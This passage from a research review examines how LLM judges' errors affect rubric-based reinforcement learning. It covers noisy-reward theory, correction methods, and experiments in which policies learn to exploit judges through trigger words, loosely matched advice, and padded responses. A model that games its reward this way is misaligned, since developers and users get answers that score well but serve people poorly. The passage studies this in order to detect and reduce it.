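Liu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to dropping rollouts on which the judges disagreed, but their results are mixed. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, dropping these rollouts added 4 points. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, a plain average of the two judges' scores combined with dropping scored 0.295, worse than either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and both judges decided which rollouts to drop, dropping raised the score only from 0.339 to 0.342.

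Some of these differences may be variation between training runs. The researchers tried several limits for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on a subset of 1,000 conversations. The score was 0.314 with no rollouts dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5%, and 0.301 with 9%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% of rollouts would lower the score while dropping 5% would raise it.

The confidence formula gives another reason to doubt these comparisons. An alternative version weights each judge by the probability of its most likely digit. In the example above, this changes the combined rating by less than 0.01, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.214 instead of 0.336. If rewards this similar can produce such different policies, an ensemble's 2.5-point lead and a 4.3-point spread between judges both need repeated runs to confirm them. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers trained five policies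 per method, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### What the judges disagreed about

Liu and colleagues looked at rollouts that the method dropped in later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model. In one, the question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a good answer to oppose this, but the response argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

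This was typical. The method dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 rollouts in these runs, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped ones. So some of these gaps may reflect GPT-4o-mini's general leniency rather than disagreement about the particular response. Two judges can rank all eight rollouts in the same order and still differ by more than the limit if one rates everything higher. Subtracting each judge's usual offset first, as Patel and colleagues do for their leaderboard, would help separate leniency from disagreement about particular responses.

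Dropping a rollout is also a weak response when only one judge is right. If DeepSeek notices that a reply tells the daughter to watch and wait, and GPT-4o-mini misses it, the policy should learn to avoid that reply, but the method ignores it. The researchers acknowledge that their filter could discard cases where only one judge catches a safety problem.

Comparing two judges doesn't reveal a mistake that both make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a judge called Jev was confidently wrong on 83 responses that every judge graded. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on all 83.

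A second judge need not cost much. For one training run, the best ensemble cost $4.46 in judge fees. GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and led to a lower score under both graders.

### The puzzle of GPT-OSS-120B

Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical and science experts about as well as frontier models did, and better than GPT-4o-mini. A result from Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this evidence on judge accuracy. On the subset of 1,000 conversations, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266.

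The low score comes mostly from cutting responses short. The researchers stopped every response at 1,024 tokens (roughly 4,000 characters) on the subset, but allowed 8,192 tokens on the full English test.

| Training judge | Responses that reached the short limit | Score with the short limit (subset) | Score with the long limit (full test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.2% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
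| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.3% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 0.208 | 0.322 |

The full test seems slightly harder, since the untrained model and the policy trained under Gemini, which seldom reached the limit, both scored a little lower on it. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B gained more than 11 points when a longer limit let it finish its responses. A response cut off halfway can't satisfy criteria about advice that would have come at the end. Truncation affected the policy trained under DeepSeek less. Three quarters of its responses reached the limit, but it gained only about two points from the longer limit, perhaps because it put the important advice first.

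The length itself came from training. Rollouts had the same limit of 1,024 tokens, so GPT-OSS-120B must have rated replies well even when they were cut off. The form of the reward may have contributed. Mahmoud and colleagues measured separate verdicts on each criterion, and extra text can raise the reward in their formula only by changing one of those verdicts. Liu and colleagues asked for a single overall rating, which allows a judge to reward a long, detailed reply for its general impression. A judge could be accurate on separate criteria and still be poor at reducing a whole rubric to one number. The two studies tested different skills, so their results don't conflict.

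Even with the long limit, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored 1.7 points below the one trained with GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-OSS-120B was the more accurate judge. The GPT-4o-mini policy lost 3.1 points, more than that gap, when another model graded it, but the regrading didn't include the GPT-OSS-120B policy. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, both policies scored 38.4%.

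GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy also depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, its balanced accuracy was 88.9% on one group of tests, close to GPT-5.4's 91.4%, but on another group it was 77.1%, against 89.4% for GPT-5.4. A judge that does well on medical criteria may therefore be less reliable when it grades an agent's work or has to give a single rating.

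## How accurate must a judge be to train on?

The kind of error a judge makes matters more than the number of errors, so no accuracy figure guarantees that a judge is good enough. The review by Gupta and Joshi includes two studies with very different outcomes. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics run, and the policy still scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% after training on correct rewards. In the other study, training with judges that were right 81% of the time or less made a policy worse than it was before training.

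Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so nothing the policy wrote could make an error more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is actually good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a particular phrase. If a judge always accepts "call a doctor if anything changes" as emergency advice, the policy can learn to write that phrase.

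### How random errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO when every output is either good or bad and the judge gives it 1 or 0. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the judge passes. Let FNR be the false-negative rate, the share of good outputs that it fails. A good output then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a bad one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the same mean m from both and divides by the same standard deviation σ, so the gap between their average advantages is

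[(1 − FNR − m) − (FPR − m)] / σ = (1 − FNR − FPR) / σ = J / σ

J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, and negative for one that passes bad outputs more often than good ones. It is balanced accuracy on a different scale (J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1). RubricEval tested 18 judges on its harder disputed criteria, where their J was therefore between 0.11 and 0.70.

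If p is the share of outputs that are bad, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The other terms are all positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, bad outputs become rarer, and a lower J mostly makes this slower. At zero, the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse.

The result assumes fixed error rates, small updates, no KL penalty, and groups large enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately. It also assumes that the policy produces both good and bad outputs at the start. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of good and bad outputs that depends on J, so a less accurate judge lowers the final quality as well as the speed of training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty in their rubric experiments.

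To test the formula, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly reversed some of the unit test results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
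| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction matched the formula in every case. The runs were too short to show whether the policies trained on noisy rewards would catch up.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their analysis of the last stage of training, but that analysis implies the opposite, that errors should disappear faster without false negatives. The first stage explains the result better. When only 13% of outputs are good, J / σ is about 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone, because false positives add much more variation to the rewards. The order reverses once most outputs are good, which is another reason why false positives do the most damage on criteria that a policy rarely satisfies.

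### Estimating J for rubric judges

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with the majority verdict of their three frontier models. The judges graded responses from the untrained policy to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The error figures in the published table must be shares of all verdicts, although they are labeled as rates, because the error and agreement figures in each row sum to about 100. To convert them to rates, a developer has to know what share of the criteria the responses actually satisfied. The last column below assumes 40%.

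| Judge | Field | Agreement | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-nano | Medicine | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-nano | Science | 84.8% | 13.0% | 2.2% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.56 |
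| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% | 0.45 |

If 40% of criteria are satisfied, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate in medicine is 10.3 / 60, or 17.2%, and its false-negative rate is 6.8 / 40, or 17.0%. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J = 0.66. The 40% figure is probably somewhat high. Weighted by points, the untrained policy satisfied 24.6% of the medical criteria and 30.2% of the science criteria, counting only those that all three frontier models passed. At those shares, GPT-4o-mini's J would be 0.59 in medicine and 0.57 in science.

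Percent agreement is misleading here, as it was in the comparison with kappa. If responses satisfy 40% of the criteria, a judge that marks every criterion as unmet has a J of 0 but still agrees with the panel 60% of the time, almost as often as Qwen3-30B-A3B does in medicine.

Every J in the table is positive. If the errors were random and each reward consisted of one verdict, a policy trained under GPT-4o-mini would learn at about 65% of the ideal speed in medicine and 55% in science, which a developer might reasonably accept for a cheaper judge. But GPT-4o-mini's errors depend on what a response contains, and J does not show which bad responses the judge passes.

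### The same J with a different result

Two hypothetical judges grade replies to the daughter in the earlier example, whose father hit his head. The only criterion is that the reply tells her to take him for emergency assessment now. Both judges pass 90% of the replies that meet the criterion and 25% of those that don't. Each has a J of 0.65 and is right 78% of the time. The first judge's errors are random. The second always passes replies that say to watch him and call a doctor if anything changes, and fails every other reply that doesn't meet the criterion.

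| Reply | Share at the start | Random errors: pass rate | Random errors: advantage | Systematic errors: pass rate | Systematic errors: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for emergency assessment now | 20% | 90% | +1.07 | 90% | +1.07 |
| Watch him and call if anything changes | 20% | 25% | −0.27 | 100% | +1.28 |
| Any other reply | 60% | 25% | −0.27 | 0% | −0.78 |

Under random errors, the policy moves toward the emergency advice and away from everything else. Under systematic errors, it moves toward both kinds of advice at first, but faster toward watching and waiting. Once replies that give neither kind of advice have become rare, watch-and-wait replies still earn 1 while emergency replies earn 0.9 on average, so the correct advice starts to disappear. When almost every reply says to watch and wait, the same judge has a false-positive rate close to 100% and a J of about −0.1, because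 the policy's replies have changed.

Egashira and colleagues produced this effect in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker. With correct rewards, both models improved from about 20% to 90%.

Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every correct answer it identified as English. In that test, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector, so both could then earn rewards for correct sums.

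Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi found that accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% when the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the chosen word was "python". The rest of the answer changed too. Answers with "Certainly" had a polite opening followed by mostly correct working, while those with "python" had computer code that the policy could not run and an invented result.

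To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues looked at how often the trigger appears before training and at its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker:

C = average of the true advantages of the outputs that contain the trigger

When a trigger was common, a negative C led to collapse and a positive C usually led to a plateau, where accuracy stops improving too early. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to disappear because correct answers seldom contained them. The trigger in the watch-and-wait example is common, and its C is negative because every reply that contains it is bad.

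Reducing the number of errors did not always help. Training reached a plateau under a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct sum. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the sum. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo's, probably because the reward now pushed them toward estimates that were consistently too high or too low.

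Occasional access to a perfect checker helped only in some cases. When the researchers used it on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued mostly improved late instead. To prevent the collapse that one trigger caused, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger, but alongside correct working.

### Errors that a group of rollouts shares

Several answers to the same prompt may fool a judge in the same way. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how often this happens with rule-based checkers in mathematics. The study covered 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). By a standard formula from survey research, eight answers with that correlation carry about as much information as

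8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was strongest for answers such as square roots and intervals, and close to zero for answers with units. Some of it may come from the difficulty of the prompts, as Xin acknowledges. If a checker makes more mistakes on hard problems, its errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each prompt.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of sampling more rollouts, but an error that raises all eight rewards equally does not mislead the policy, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The correlation of 0.53 can include both these errors and errors that affect only some of the rollouts, so it doesn't show how much the errors would harm training. The figure also comes only from rule-based checkers, though a language model judge that reads one criterion too loosely could easily produce similar clusters of errors.

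### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, it may be possible to adjust for the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

The corrected reward averages 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, as a perfect judge's rewards would. But when J is small, dividing by it magnifies every remaining error. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It replaces the advantage with FNR for a passed output and FNR − 1 for a failed one. At a false-negative rate of 20%, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The weights average zero over good outputs and −J over bad ones, so the policy moves away from bad outputs.

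In ordinary GRPO, applying the backward correction to the raw rewards would have no effect, because it shifts and stretches them all equally and GRPO's normalization undoes that. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections in place of the usual advantage. Even then, the main benefit under random errors may be larger training steps, since uncorrected training already moves in the right direction on average. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

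With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives added at random, both corrections gave results close to those from training on clean rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based checker. To keep a running estimate of the false-negative rate, they had a small language model re-examine a sample of the answers the checker had rejected. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

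| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model judge | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The correction improved results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Training with the language model judge produced a worse policy than training with the checker in every case, and it left Llama worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model verifier in this study had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on one of the tests, which gives a J of 0.50. If the training judge had similar error rates, the formula wrongly predicts that Llama would improve.

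In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, while the false-positive rate was 20% for all of them. J was positive for every format, but uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with one correction raised it to 31.2, and with the other to 31.9. Such a large improvement is surprising because both corrections assume that the error rates don't vary. The drop without correction is also hard to reconcile with Egashira and colleagues' finding that false negatives mostly delay learning.

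The corrections have failed elsewhere. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers for training, and the forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested against a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger.

### What 58 studies support

Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Distinguishing random from systematic errors resolves many of the apparent contradictions between these studies. Claims that training tolerates noisy rewards mostly come from studies of random reversals, while claims that noise is destructive often come from studies of systematic errors.

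Random errors aren't always harmless, though. Reversing 30% of the rewards gives a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues tried it. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, either of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score.

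A positive result doesn't prove that a reward was informative, either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on one mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the formula predicts no systematic gain. Some researchers think the model had already seen the test problems, while others think training amplified useful habits it already had. The gain did not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, as do many of the rubric experiments.

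In one study covered by the synthesis, policies improved with judges that were at least 92% accurate and got worse with judges at 81%. GPT-OSS-120B barely reaches 92% on the medical and science criteria, and GPT-4o-mini is close to or below 81%. These numbers may not work as general cut-offs, because they come from one study and a judge's accuracy depends on how many outputs are good. A checklist judge has also trained better policies than reward models that scored higher on a standard accuracy test.

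### From one verdict to a whole rubric

Nearly all of these results concern a single verdict on a whole answer. A rubric reward adds up many verdicts, and each criterion has its own error rates. If the errors are random, the average reward for a rollout is

[w₁(FPR₁ + J₁t₁) + w₂(FPR₂ + J₂t₂) + …] / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where t is 1 if the rollout really satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise. The false-positive terms are the same for every rollout, so GRPO removes them. What remains is a rubric in which each weight has been multiplied by the judge's J for that criterion.

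Random errors can therefore change what the policy learns from a rubric, not just how fast it learns. Suppose the emergency advice has a weight of 1.0 and the question about which blood thinner he takes has a weight of 0.3. If J is 0.3 for the advice, which is hard to judge, and 0.9 for the question, their effective weights are 0.30 and 0.27, so the policy would learn to value the two almost equally. A criterion with a negative J, such as a pitfall worded the wrong way round, would push the policy in the wrong direction even if the rubric's average J were high. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which reversing the meaning of rubrics cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less harm.

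Each added verdict also adds noise to the score. Suppose two rollouts differ on one criterion, and the judge makes random errors on 17% of verdicts, about GPT-4o-mini's rate in medicine. The worse rollout scores higher 3% of the time if that criterion is the whole rubric, and 24% of the time if the rubric also has nine others of equal weight on which the rollouts don't differ. The better rollout still scores higher more often than the worse one, so the policy improves on average, but it needs more comparisons.

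The backward correction could be more useful here than in mathematics. Dividing each verdict by the J for its criterion would restore the intended weights, and GRPO would not cancel the change, because the divisors would differ between criteria. But a developer would need error rates for every criterion, which is feasible for a fixed rubric with ten items but hardly possible for thousands of rubrics written for individual prompts. The correction would also not fix the problem of a phrase that the judge always accepts. To find such a phrase, the developer has to read the rollouts that the judge passes but a more reliable grader fails, and look for what they have in common.

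## Do models learn to exploit the judge or the rubric?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger graders throughout four training runs. With a weak judge, a growing share of the new credit the policy earned was for criteria it hadn't met. With a strong judge, that share stayed low, but the responses became so long that language models grading without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's responses.

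A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. The judge might accept "call his doctor" as advice to seek emergency assessment, even though the rubric doesn't allow it. If the rubric omits something that matters, a reply to the worried daughter could satisfy every criterion and still bury the advice to go to hospital under two pages about blood thinners, some of it false. A better judge would reject "call his doctor" but would still give the two-page reply full marks, because it meets every criterion.

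### Credit that stronger judges reject

All four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics from RubricHub, two on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. The training settings were otherwise identical.

Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per field. The researchers looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge passed at this check but not at the previous one:

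exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and all three reference judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two of the three reject doesn't count, so the measure is conservative.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
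|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies satisfied more criteria according to the reference judges, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

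Ordinary judging errors alone could explain the starting rates. The error figures given earlier for the untrained policy imply that roughly 37% of GPT-4o-mini's passes in medicine would be wrong, and 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The evidence of exploitation is therefore the rise from 39% to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. In medicine, though, the strong judge's rate is about what its ordinary errors would produce, so the policy may not have learned to exploit it.

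Another, less worrying reason the rate could climb is that real new passes become rare once a policy has learned most of what it can, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new passes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising to the end of training while the reference judges' reward did not. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy did improve under the weak judge at first, but the training reward didn't show when it stopped improving.

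HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader (GPT-4.1) and rubrics by physicians, followed the same course:

| Training step | Trained under GPT-4o-mini | Trained under GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini lost 19% of its gain, based on the paper's figures (the paper reports a quarter). At step 50 the two policies were level, so a short trial wouldn't have shown which judge was better. This may partly explain why the Berkeley comparison of five judges, which trained for only 100 steps, didn't find GPT-OSS-120B ahead.

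### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why the judge had made the mistake, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The examples below illustrate the three main types using the case of the father who hit his head.

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Explains the bleeding risk and lists at least two warning signs | An explanation of the risk with no warning signs |
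| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull | "Be extra careful, since he takes a blood thinner" |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Tells her to take him for emergency assessment now | "Contact his doctor about the fall" |

In a third of all the cases, the judge passed a criterion that joined two requirements when the response met only one. It did so even though the grading prompt told it to pass such a criterion only if the response met every part. Splitting compound criteria into atomic ones would prevent this mistake. The other two types are harder to fix by rewriting, because the criteria in those examples are already fairly clear.

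GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of grading with rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. The sorting method could also account for some of the similarity. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each mistake, so it could label two judges' errors "loose matching" even if the judges accepted quite different phrases. The types therefore help rubric writers, but they don't identify the phrases a policy has learned to use.

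### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a signal that needs no other judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to a prompt.
2. Calculate the probability that the policy gives each token of those responses when the rubric is in its instructions.
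3. Calculate the probability it gives the same tokens when it has only the prompt.
4. Average the difference over tokens, responses and prompts:

gap = log probability without the rubric − log probability with the rubric

If every token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or −0.22. As the policy learns to cover the criteria without being told them, the gap moves toward zero. If the gap stops closing while the training reward keeps rising, the policy is probably earning the extra reward from the judge's mistakes.

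The comparison works because the policy scores far higher on the rubric when its instructions include the rubric. In medicine, even the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 when given the criteria, while the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without them. So the untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required, and training mainly had to teach it which points to include.

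In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in reference reward, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the last check. The gap also correlated with the reference reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 in each run, but the timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two curves that rise and level off together will correlate strongly.

The practical benefit was small in these runs. Across the three policy sizes trained under the weak medical judge, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The benefit would presumably be larger in a longer run, where the policy has more time to get worse.

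The gap also can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so the run looked healthy by that measure.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

The three reference judges then compared the final policy from that run with the original model on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, each judge compared each pair in both orders and rated the responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations.

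| Average rating without the rubric | Medical prompts: original → trained | HealthBench: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved, and responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. GPT-5.4's ratings showed the same pattern in all four runs. But replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

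Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what each one checks:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
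| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All criteria that ask for content** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All criteria against faults** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. With weights like these, adding another relevant-looking paragraph can raise the score a lot and lowers it very little, if at all. Disclaimers improved most, perhaps because a policy can attach "consult a healthcare provider" to nearly any response. The imbalance is understandable, since an author can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might mislead. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on content and 22.5% on avoiding faults.

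### How much the comparison proves

The most serious objection is that no person graded these pairs. The reference judges match experts reasonably well on single criteria, but that is weak evidence that their overall preferences match too. The experts in the research-plan study by Goel and colleagues also found the rubric-trained plans needlessly complex, yet mostly preferred them. Training in that study penalized excess length, so the plans may have been better balanced. But it is also possible that people value completeness more than these judges do.

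Even the judges without the rubric had a prompt that scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two errors and a 1 for five or more. Under the same prompt, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response. A response that triples in length will usually contain more false claims even if the proportion of false claims stays the same.

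The researchers' analysis suggests that this happened to some extent. They followed 200 prompts through training and found that responses satisfying more content criteria contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). More false claims are still bad for a patient, who may act on any of them. But the drop in the correctness rating doesn't show that the policy's individual claims became less accurate.

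The explanation based on the rubrics' weights is also unproven. The correlations compare each prompt with itself at different stages of training, which controls for differences in difficulty between prompts but not for the effect of time, so any two quantities that rise during training will appear related. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational and suggest testing the explanation directly by reweighting the criteria or adding criteria against specific faults.

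The effect is much weaker on HealthBench. Among pairs with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 82% of the medical prompts but only 57% of the HealthBench conversations. Mahmoud and colleagues say this fits HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but the criteria can't explain the difference, because the same trained policy wrote both sets of responses and judges without the rubric never saw the criteria. Length is a likelier reason, since the policy's responses averaged about 3,400 characters on HealthBench and 5,800 on the medical prompts.

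Each setting had only one training run, and Gupta and Joshi count this study among several important results that rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Chance is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in all four runs, although it could affect the size of the differences. The results are good evidence that the policies gained completeness by writing far more. Physicians would need to judge whether the longer responses leave patients worse off, and the same policy's HealthBench score rose by ten points on criteria that physicians wrote.

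### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many overlapping biases, and no one can observe the true quality of a response, so it is hard to tell when exploitation begins or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, gives the policy

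reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers record the bonus separately from the ordinary score, so they can see when the policy starts to gain from the bonus instead of from better answers. The ordinary score is only a stand-in for quality because it also comes from a language model with biases.

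They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with four features for each dataset. They counted exploitation as starting once the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had each passed its threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. The choice of thresholds mattered most for the format bonus, where the start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

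| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular wording | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular wording | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Praise of its own answer | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Praise of its own answer | 0.53 | Step 478 |
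| Instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Never |
| Health | A fixed format | – | Never |

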